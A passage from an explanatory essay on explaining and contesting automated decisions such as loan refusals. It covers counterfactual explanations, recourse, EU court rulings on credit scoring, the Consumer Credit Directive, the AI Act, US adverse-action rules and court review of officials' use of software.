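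Taylor would rather judge automated decisions by their outcomes. If a lender's software consistently favours the rich, people can object to that without knowing how it works. This is sensible for finding patterns across many decisions, but it does little for an applicant whose file contains someone else's missed payments, because the lender's overall results might still be excellent. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal that a decision was unjustified, but they think such cases are too rare to justify a right to explanations. It is hard to know how rare they are, though, because people who never learn why they were refused seldom discover that the refusal was a mistake.

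### Whether software faces a double standard

Human reasoning is opaque too. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) point out that people often invent reasons after the fact, and that a judge may settle on a fair result before looking for a precedent to support it. People accept reasons that refer to beliefs and aims, without asking for a description of brain activity. Zerilli and colleagues think comparable explanations, such as a list of the factors that counted and how much each one mattered, should be enough for software. They see no good reason to demand access to a network's inner workings, or to give up an accurate model because nobody can inspect it. They still support a right to explanation but disagree with others about what it should include.

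People seem to demand more from algorithms than from human decision makers. Emma Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, describes research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think this happens because people wrongly believe they understand how other people decide. Institutions could remove the double standard by asking more of human decision makers instead of less of software.

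The philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, whom Taylor cites, defend a higher standard for software. One of their examples is a Boeing 737 Max crash that killed 189 people. The plane's stability software relied heavily on a single sensor, and when that sensor failed, the software pushed the nose down. Saying that the software "believed" the plane was climbing too steeply wouldn't reveal the design flaw that let one bad sensor cause a disaster. Engineers can inspect and redesign software far more easily than anyone can redesign a brain, so they are more responsible for what it does. Günther and Kasirzadeh add that some networks combine their inputs into quantities that match no human concept. Nobody can honestly explain such a network in terms of beliefs and reasons, so only a technical description is possible.

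The crash is a convincing example for engineers and investigators, but a refused applicant could do little with a description of a network's design. If nobody can explain the grounds for a model's refusal in ordinary words, perhaps the bank should use a different model.

Vredenburgh avoids the accusation of a double standard because her argument applies to any powerful institution. Her opening example involves no software. It is Kafka's novel *The Trial*, in which the authorities arrest and execute a man without ever telling him the charge.

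### Changing the next decision or reversing this one

Contestability is a person's ability to show that an institution should reverse its decision, whereas recourse is what the person can change to get a different decision next time.

If the low income and missed payments on the refused applicant's file are both correct, the applicant may want recourse. An adequate income would lower the estimate to 18%, so the applicant could look for better-paid work and apply again. But if the missed payments belong to someone else, correcting the record would lower the estimate to 12%, and the bank should approve the loan without the applicant changing anything.

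Good recourse changes the outcome the model predicts as well as the decision. A higher income, for example, should make a loan applicant more likely to repay. In an example from Freiesleben and colleagues, an applicant could have reversed a refusal by asking to borrow slightly more (1,382 instead of 1,344), but the larger loan wouldn't have made that person more likely to repay. A counterfactual also doesn't show how to make a change or what else would change with it. Getting better-paid work usually means changing jobs, and the model may count a short time in a job against the applicant.

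Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, point out that recourse and contestability usually depend on different facts. Advice about the next application has to concern things people can change, such as their income, while a complaint about discrimination often concerns things they can't easily change, such as race or age. So a single counterfactual is unlikely to serve both purposes. Advice on recourse is also given without questioning the refusal, so someone who follows it after a mistaken refusal does extra work to make up for the bank's error.

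Huang and Grote also distinguish evidence strong enough to make an institution review a case from evidence strong enough to make it reverse the decision. They call a decision contestable if the person has enough evidence for a review. Freiesleben and colleagues focus mainly on what would justify a reversal.

### What a strange explanation proves

Many researchers expect explanations to help people contest decisions by revealing that a model has behaved oddly. Freiesleben and colleagues examined how much a conflict between an explanation and common sense can prove. They assumed that three common intuitions were correct and matched each with a type of explanation that might conflict with it.

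| Intuition | Conflicting explanation | What the conflict proves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Very similar people should get the same decision | A counterfactual that differs only slightly from the applicant | A wrong decision somewhere nearby |
| More income should never make an applicant look riskier | A LIME weight that points the other way | A wrong estimate somewhere nearby |
| Certain facts are enough to justify approval | An anchor under which similar facts lead to refusal | A wrong decision somewhere nearby |

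"Nearby" means among possible applicants whose records are close to this applicant's. The LIME result also requires LIME's formula to fit the model closely enough, and the anchor result requires enough overlap between the two rules.

The theorem about counterfactuals is the easiest to follow. Suppose two applicants are so similar that the same decision is correct for both. If the model refuses one and approves the other, it must be wrong about one of them, but the theorem doesn't show which.

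When a model refuses one applicant but would approve a very similar one, the mistake can be the approval. Freiesleben and colleagues give an example, adapted here to loans. Suppose every applicant has a score from 0 to 100 that equals their true percentage chance of repaying, and the lender should approve everyone who scores at least 50. Its faulty model instead approves people who score between 25 and 75. An applicant who scores 20 is refused, but the model would approve the same person at 26. The applicant may complain that such a small difference shouldn't matter, but the refusal is correct because both scores are far below 50. The model's mistake is that it would approve the applicant at 26.

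Freiesleben and colleagues consider an error on a nearby case a very weak signal, since most models make some errors. This seems too dismissive. If two applicants deserve the same decision but the model treats them differently, exactly one of its decisions is wrong, which is a good reason to review both. It is harder to know whether they deserve the same decision. Any threshold separates some people who are almost identical, and it may rightly fall between these two applicants.

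A conflict with LIME proves even less, because a wrong estimate can still fall on the correct side of the threshold. People's intuitions can also be wrong. For example, a very high income may come from irregular self-employment and be a worse sign than a moderate one.

The result for anchors is less convincing. In the counterexample, the person doesn't meet the conditions of the human rule. If an applicant does meet them and the rule is correct, the refusal is wrong on the evidence, but the rule proves this without the anchor.

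A strange explanation may still support a complaint about the whole system. The model that would have approved the larger loan was a decision tree that the researchers had allowed to grow without limit. It classified about 68% of cases correctly, while approving everyone in the dataset would have been correct about 70% of the time. A lender would struggle to defend using such a model, but the applicant would still have to show that this refusal was wrong.

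### Evidence that can reverse a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that a bank should accept if it wants to follow its own policy: wrong data about the person, relevant facts that the system ignored, and disagreement among equally good models.

Wrong data is the most straightforward ground for contesting a decision. A bank's file may list a job the applicant has left or count one debt twice. Suppose the applicant proves that the missed payments aren't theirs, and the corrected record lowers the model's estimate to 12%. The bank can then defend the refusal only by doubting the model it relies on. To show this, the applicant has to see the whole record, including anything the bank obtained from other sources. They also need the model's estimate for the corrected record, because some errors don't change the decision. If the correction lowered the estimate only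 to 22%, the bank would still refuse.

Explanations are an unreliable way to find such errors. Huang and Grote imagine Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. A counterfactual would reveal the mistake if it gave the debt-to-income ratio she needed, because she could see that hers was already low enough. But the bank might instead tell her that a larger deposit would have brought approval. The bank could more simply show Aisha her record and ask whether it is right.

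Freiesleben and colleagues use the term "overruling evidence" for facts that the system didn't consider and that would change the decision. The applicant who missed payments while in hospital can accept the bank's estimate for the recorded facts but argue that the estimate would fall below the threshold if the bank took the hospital stay into account. The bank's model can't confirm this, because it has no input for illness. The applicant has to make the case, perhaps with a letter from the hospital and proof of paying on time before and since, and the result may depend on negotiation. Freiesleben and colleagues think institutions should be especially willing to listen when their model performs poorly or its prediction for the person is very uncertain.

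Explanations can help people find out which facts to offer. In another example from Huang and Grote, a hospital's model predicts that a man called Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and a counterfactual shows that the risk would not be high if he weren't vegan. Vegan diets often contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron, so the usual connection doesn't apply to him. The counterfactual shows him that his diagnosis is relevant, though it doesn't prove the prediction wrong. He would need to know a fair amount of medicine to notice that the diagnosis matters.

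Disagreement among equally good models is a stronger reason to review a decision than to reverse it. The applicant also can't demonstrate the disagreement without the bank's help, because the bank would have to train the other models. Freiesleben and colleagues want the bank to choose those models at random and without regard to the applicant's record, presumably so that it can't select ones that agree with its decision.

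All this would take institutions time and money, and giving people access to a model might expose trade secrets. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that a right to contest decisions could be meaningless without these measures, and that an institution that can't support challenges perhaps shouldn't automate the decision.

Freiesleben and colleagues accept that people can also contest decisions on ethical grounds, for example because the data reflect past discrimination. Their approach works best when the institution wants to correct its mistakes. A bank has some reason to listen because it loses money when it refuses good borrowers, but a benefits agency that saves money whenever it wrongly refuses a claim has less reason to.

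### Letting people test their own counterfactuals

A refusal usually has many true counterfactuals, and the institution can choose which to disclose. Huang and Grote imagine a job applicant called Kenji, who would have got the job if he had had one more year of experience, or if he had been white. An employer that mentions only his experience tells him the truth but leaves out his best reason to complain. Huang and Grote argue that he should be able to rely on the counterfactual about race even if the one about experience involves a smaller change.

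The employer also can't test only one forbidden feature at a time. A model might reject a woman who isn't white, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were changed, but accept her if both were changed. With ten forbidden features and one alternative value for each, there are 1,023 combinations of changes to check.

Huang and Grote propose letting people choose which changes to test and run them on the model a limited number of times. Behm could have checked whether a better personality score would have got him an interview, and then whether anything else would have. Letting people choose the tests would make it harder for employers to disclose only convenient explanations, and it would let people use what they know about their own lives. But Behm would still have had to show that his illness caused the low score and didn't affect his work. He had reports from earlier jobs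 to support him, which another candidate with the same score might lack.

The proposal has several other limits:

- With enough queries, someone could reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people. Institutions would therefore have to limit the number, which makes it more likely that a person runs out before finding the problem.
- People may not know what to ask. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient with an unexplained headache, who knows everything about their own habits except which one matters. They suggest caseworkers to help, as Vredenburgh does, and this adds to the cost.
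- People who understand a model can adjust their applications to suit it. This is easier for those who already have money and education, so it could increase inequality.
- A model may not take race as an input but still rely on something closely related, such as an address. Changing only the applicant's race would then reveal nothing.

Huang and Grote don't try to settle how much of a burden is acceptable. That probably varies with the complaint. An applicant who has found an error in their record needs only one query, using the corrected record, while someone who suspects discrimination may need dozens.

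They also assume, for simplicity, that software makes the decision alone. If a loan officer decides with the model's advice, a query shows what the model would have recommended, but not what the officer would have done. Someone at the bank must also have the authority to change the result. Vredenburgh notes that a person who learns why an agency denied them benefits can't use the explanation to overturn the denial without an appeals process, and that an appeals process achieves little if people can't tell whether to appeal.

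## What the law requires to be explained

Whether a refused applicant has a legal right to an explanation depends on the country, the kind of decision and how much of it was automated. In the European Union, the main sources are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive and the AI Act. American law requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, whether or not they used software. Public officials in many countries must be able to defend their decisions in court, and some judges have applied the same standards to decisions made with automated tools.

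| Rule | Who explains | To whom | What they must explain | How the decision was reached, or why it is right? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Article 15 | The company that controls the personal data | The person the data describe | The procedure and principles it applied to the data | How |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | The lender | The consumer | The credit assessment and its effect on the decision | How, and arguably why |
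| AI Act, Article 13 | The system's developer | The organisation using it | How to interpret and use the output | How |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation using the system | The person affected | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Mostly how |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | The lender | The applicant | The principal reasons for refusal | How |
| Canadian judicial review | The public body | The person affected, and the court | The reasons for the decision | Why |

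### A refused phone contract

The leading European case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company refused an Austrian woman, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-assessment company, had rated her not creditworthy in an automated assessment. The judgment describes the long dispute that followed.

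The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and the Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to provide it. The company went to court, arguing that it had a trade secret to protect. In October 2019 the court found that the company had broken the law. It had sent CK a score and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. The information it sent suggested that her credit standing was very good, which made the refusal harder to understand.

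Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had done enough, although the company had provided nothing further. CK challenged this in a second court, which asked an expert what CK would need. The expert listed CK's personal data, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores the company had calculated by the same rule over a year, so that CK could check whether the company's account was accurate.

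The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that the company has to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data, in a concise and intelligible form. Providing only a complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. But a company can't use the complexity of its calculations as a reason to refuse an explanation. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the person must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how it used them.

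Under this ruling, the bank in the loan example couldn't satisfy the law just by sending the applicant its formula for $z$. It would probably be enough to say that it estimated the chance of default from income and past payments, that the estimate was 24%, and that it refuses anyone above 20%. The Court wants people to understand the reasons that led to a decision so that they can contest it, but it doesn't require the company to justify those reasons. The bank wouldn't have to show that 20% is a sensible limit, or that missed payments deserve so much weight.

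The words "actually applied" suggest that the explanation must also be faithful to how the decision was made. A bank may therefore break the law if it asks a language model to defend a refusal and sends the applicant the result, even if the defence is sensible. A model's stated reasons can omit what changed its answer, so the bank would need to test them before relying on them.

The Court suggested that a national court could accept a statement of how far a change in the person's data would have changed the result. Such a statement is close to a counterfactual explanation and would be easy to understand, but it might tell the applicant very little. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proves that a counterfactual gives no reliable information about a model's other decisions unless it comes with a range of cases in which it still holds. A bank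 might truthfully say that €5,000 more in savings would have brought approval, while its model would still refuse someone with €6,000 more. The paper proposes adding a card that states the range. In one example, the advice holds as long as the applicant increases their savings by enough and doesn't open a checking account.

To check whether her data are correct, CK has to use a separate part of the same article, which gives people access to their data, rather than her right to this explanation. The GDPR also lets people have errors corrected. An applicant whose file contains someone else's missed payments may benefit more from seeing the record than from getting the explanation.

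### Trade secrets

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if that access would reveal a company's trade secrets. The Court ruled that the GDPR doesn't allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that wants to withhold information has to give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the person's interests against the company's and decides how much to disclose. The same procedure applies to other people's personal data, such as the list of scores that the expert wanted.

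This removes a company's power to decide what is secret. It also lets someone with access to the full calculation check whether the company's simple explanation matches it, which the recipient usually can't do. But the authority or court needs the time and expertise to do this, and the process can be slow. In CK's case, the judgment came more than five years after an Austrian court had ruled in her favour, and the case then went back to the court in Vienna to decide what Dun & Bradstreet must tell her.

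### When a score counts as a decision

Although the phone company refused CK, Dun & Bradstreet had to provide the explanation because of a December 2023 ruling about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a SCHUFA score, and SCHUFA gave the applicant only general information about its method. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a score and that the lender had made the decision.

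The GDPR restricts decisions that are based "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Companies may make such decisions only if a contract requires it, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If they rely on a contract or consent, they must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

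The Court of Justice held that an agency that produces a score is itself making an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise the applicant could be left without an explanation from either company, since the lender may not know how the agency calculated the score and the agency could say that it decides nothing. The ruling makes the agency, which has the evidence, responsible for explaining the score, at least when only two companies are involved.

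It remains unclear how strongly a lender must draw on a score for the GDPR's right to an explanation to apply. A loan officer who follows the software in 99% of cases surely draws strongly on it. One who overrides it in a quarter of cases may not, which would leave the right uncertain.

### Credit law and the case for justification

The Consumer Credit Directive avoids most of this difficulty. Under Article 18, a consumer can demand an explanation whenever the lender's assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data, even if a loan officer makes the final decision. The lender must explain the assessment clearly and comprehensibly. The explanation must include the logic and risks of the automated processing, as well as its significance and effects on the decision. The consumer can also give their view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision. EU countries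 had to apply national laws based on the directive from 20 November 2026, so its meaning is largely untested in court.

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, argues that Article 18 entitles consumers to a legal justification as well as a technical explanation. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Most methods for explaining models were designed to help developers find faults and improve performance.
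2. Consumers need something different, namely knowledge they can use to protect their interests and challenge a decision.
3. Weights, formulas and a bare statement that the lender used AI don't give them this. Even lawyers who saw the output of methods such as LIME and SHAP were unsure what to make of it.
4. The right to an explanation would therefore be empty unless it included reasons for the decision, meaning the facts of the case and the relevant law and contract terms, connected by an argument.

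Górski compares a bank that uses a credit score with a judge who consults an expert. Polish judges rarely depart from expert opinions, but they can't justify a judgment just by saying the expert decided the case. Similarly, the bank should have to explain why the score supports a refusal. Górski finds support in the directive's wording, which covers the significance and effects of the processing as well as its logic. European data protection guidelines also say that companies should explain why they consider each category of data relevant, which is partly a request for justification.

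There is a good case for a narrower reading. The "effects" of automated processing on a decision are most naturally the difference it made, which concerns how the lender reached the decision. The directive's wording also resembles that of the GDPR, which the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted as requiring an explanation of the procedure and principles that a company actually applied. Górski doesn't discuss that judgment. Some earlier rulings were narrower still. Górski reports that an appeal court in Amsterdam required companies to disclose only the general weights their systems gave to different factors, and that an Austrian federal court took a similar view. The Court of Justice has since said that people have a right to an explanation of the result in their own case, so general weights alone are probably no longer enough.

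The narrower reading seems to fit the text better, though Górski is persuasive about what consumers need. A consumer can still demand justification later. Article 18 requires lenders to base their assessments on relevant, accurate information about a person's finances, and to use only what is necessary and proportionate to the loan. An applicant who learns that the bank counted their postcode can ask for a review and argue that it shouldn't have, and the bank would then have to defend its choice.

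Górski suggests that language models could eventually write the justifications, with a layer of expert rules to reduce errors. These justifications, like the arguments of the imagined Justifiable AI, might include reasons that played no part in the refusal.

### Article 86 and the postponed duties

Article 13 of the AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to give deployers, the organisations that use the systems, enough information to interpret the output. Article 86 requires deployers to explain decisions to the people affected. Annex III lists the relevant high-risk uses, including hiring, education, public benefits and credit scoring.

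A person can invoke Article 86 if a deployer bases a decision on such a system's output, the decision affects them significantly, and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision doesn't have to be fully automated, so the article covers a recruiter who rejects someone because of a score. The deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A generous court might read "main elements" to include the grounds for the decision. BEUC, a European consumer organisation, campaigned for the right. Its *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) says the explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively, although the article doesn't say this.

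Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Górski concludes that it therefore doesn't apply to consumer credit, which the Consumer Credit Directive covers. Article 86 matters more to rejected job applicants, students and benefit claimants.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act and postponed its main duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The starting date of Article 86, which contains the right to explanation, did not formally change. The amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in a later chapter. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general starting date is still 2 August 2026, and *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) says that the remaining provisions began to apply then. Before the amendment, the Austrian Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment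 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025) gave the same date for the right to explanation.

But few people may be able to use the right yet. The rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed, so a deployer could argue that no system is officially high-risk before December 2027. Someone seeking an explanation could reply that Article 86 refers to systems listed in Annex III, and that the list already exists.

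The amended Article 111 is a bigger obstacle. Under it, the Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market before December 2027 only if their design changes significantly from then on. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If an employer uses screening software that it bought in 2025, Article 111, read literally, exempts the employer from Article 86 until the developer significantly redesigns the software, which may never happen. The regulation's preamble presents the exemption mainly as relief from product requirements, so a court might decide that it doesn't affect individual rights.

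Even a deployer that accepts the duty now may struggle to fulfil it, because its supplier doesn't have to provide the information required by Article 13 until December 2027.

### American reasons for refusing credit

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. A lender generally has 30 days to notify an applicant of a refusal, and must either state the specific reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. It can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score or didn't meet its internal standards. The official commentary adds that the reasons must be ones the lender actually considered, and that listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant.

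For the applicant in the loan example, the notice might list insufficient income and late payments, both of which are on the government's sample form. The lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against someone. It could write "length of residence", for instance, without saying whether the applicant's was too short. The law therefore requires the lender to give only a limited account of how it reached the decision, without having to justify it.

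The commentary also describes two ways to choose the reasons from a credit score. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below people who only just passed, or furthest below all applicants. As the Shapley example showed, changing the comparison can change the main reason, so two lawful notices about the same refusal could give different reasons.

In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees these rules, said that lenders couldn't use a complex algorithm if it prevented them from giving specific and accurate reasons. In 2023 it added that ticking the closest box on the sample form wasn't enough if the box didn't reflect the real reason. The bureau withdrew both documents in May 2025, along with dozens of others. Lenders still have to give specific reasons, because the withdrawal didn't change the statute or the regulation. A court could also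 still reach the same conclusion about complex models. But unlike European companies, which have an explicit warning from the Court of Justice that complexity is no excuse, US lenders no longer have one from their regulator.

If the lender relied on a credit report, another federal law requires it to name the agency that supplied the report. The applicant can then get a free copy and dispute any errors.

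Colorado has tried to extend such duties beyond credit. A 2024 law would have required companies to state the principal reasons for adverse decisions about matters such as jobs and housing if a high-risk AI system had played a substantial part. The state postponed that law, then replaced it in 2026 with SB 26-189, which takes effect in January 2027. The new law requires a plain-language description of an adverse decision and the technology's role in it, and gives people a way to correct wrong data and ask for human review. Like Article 86, it is mainly about what the system did.

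### How courts review officials

Judges had ways of reviewing officials' decisions long before officials used software. The leading Canadian case, *Vavilov* (2019), concerned Alexander Vavilov, who was born in Toronto to parents who turned out to be Russian spies. Canada gives citizenship to almost everyone born there, except the children of diplomats and some other representatives of foreign governments. An official applied that exception to Vavilov and cancelled his citizenship.

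The Supreme Court of Canada distinguished two standards for reviewing officials' decisions. Under the correctness standard, judges decide the question for themselves. They use it mainly for constitutional questions and legal questions that matter to the whole legal system, so it isn't the same as asking whether a decision's outcome was correct. For most other decisions, judges ask whether the decision was reasonable, meaning its reasoning must be coherent and fit the facts and the law. The decision in Vavilov's case was unreasonable because the official had ignored strong arguments that the exception covered only people with diplomatic immunity.

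This standard requires the official to justify the decision. The Court said "it is not enough for the outcome of a decision to be justifiable". When an official owes someone reasons, those reasons must support the decision, and judges won't normally supply better ones. The reasons must also be fuller when more is at stake for the person. A public agency would probably fail this test if it defended a refusal only by saying that its model had estimated a high risk.

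However, reasonableness review doesn't usually reveal whether the stated reasons were the real ones. In *Haghshenas* (2023), an applicant for a Canadian work permit objected that immigration staff had used a software tool called Chinook. The Federal Court found that an officer had made the decision, and said it would review the decision for reasonableness regardless of whether artificial intelligence had been used. A decision could therefore pass review even if the officer followed a faulty recommendation and then wrote sensible reasons for it. A separate Canadian government directive on automated decisions requires federal departments to explain both how and why they reached a decision.

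The Wisconsin Supreme Court took a similar approach when it upheld Eric Loomis's sentence in 2016. It allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores as long as the score didn't determine the sentence and the judge gave independent reasons for the sentence. As Górski notes, the court accepted that the program's method could stay secret because the judge had given independent reasons. Those reasons protected Loomis from a sentence based on the score alone, but they couldn't show how much the score had influenced the judge.

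Other courts have looked more closely at the software. In 2019, Italy's highest administrative court considered an algorithm that had sent teachers to distant provinces while giving lower-ranked colleagues the places they wanted. It held that the people affected must be able to learn the algorithm's rules and that a judge must be able to review them fully. In 2017, a federal judge in Houston allowed teachers to pursue a constitutional claim because they had no meaningful way to check the secret calculations behind scores that could get them fired.

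Review can fail at the outset if a court finds that no decision was made, as happened in the Australian case *Pintarich* (2018). A computer-generated letter from the tax office appeared to tell a man that a lump sum would settle his debt, including interest. He paid it, and the office later demanded more. Most of the judges held that the letter wasn't a decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of making one, so it didn't bind the tax office. A dissenting judge warned that the law had to keep up with automated decision-making.

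Australian courts provided a remedy against Robodebt. In 2019 the government conceded a case brought by Deanna Amato, whose tax refund it had taken to pay a debt calculated from averaged income. The software's method was already known, but the Federal Court declared that the information the government had used couldn't support the conclusion that she owed the money.
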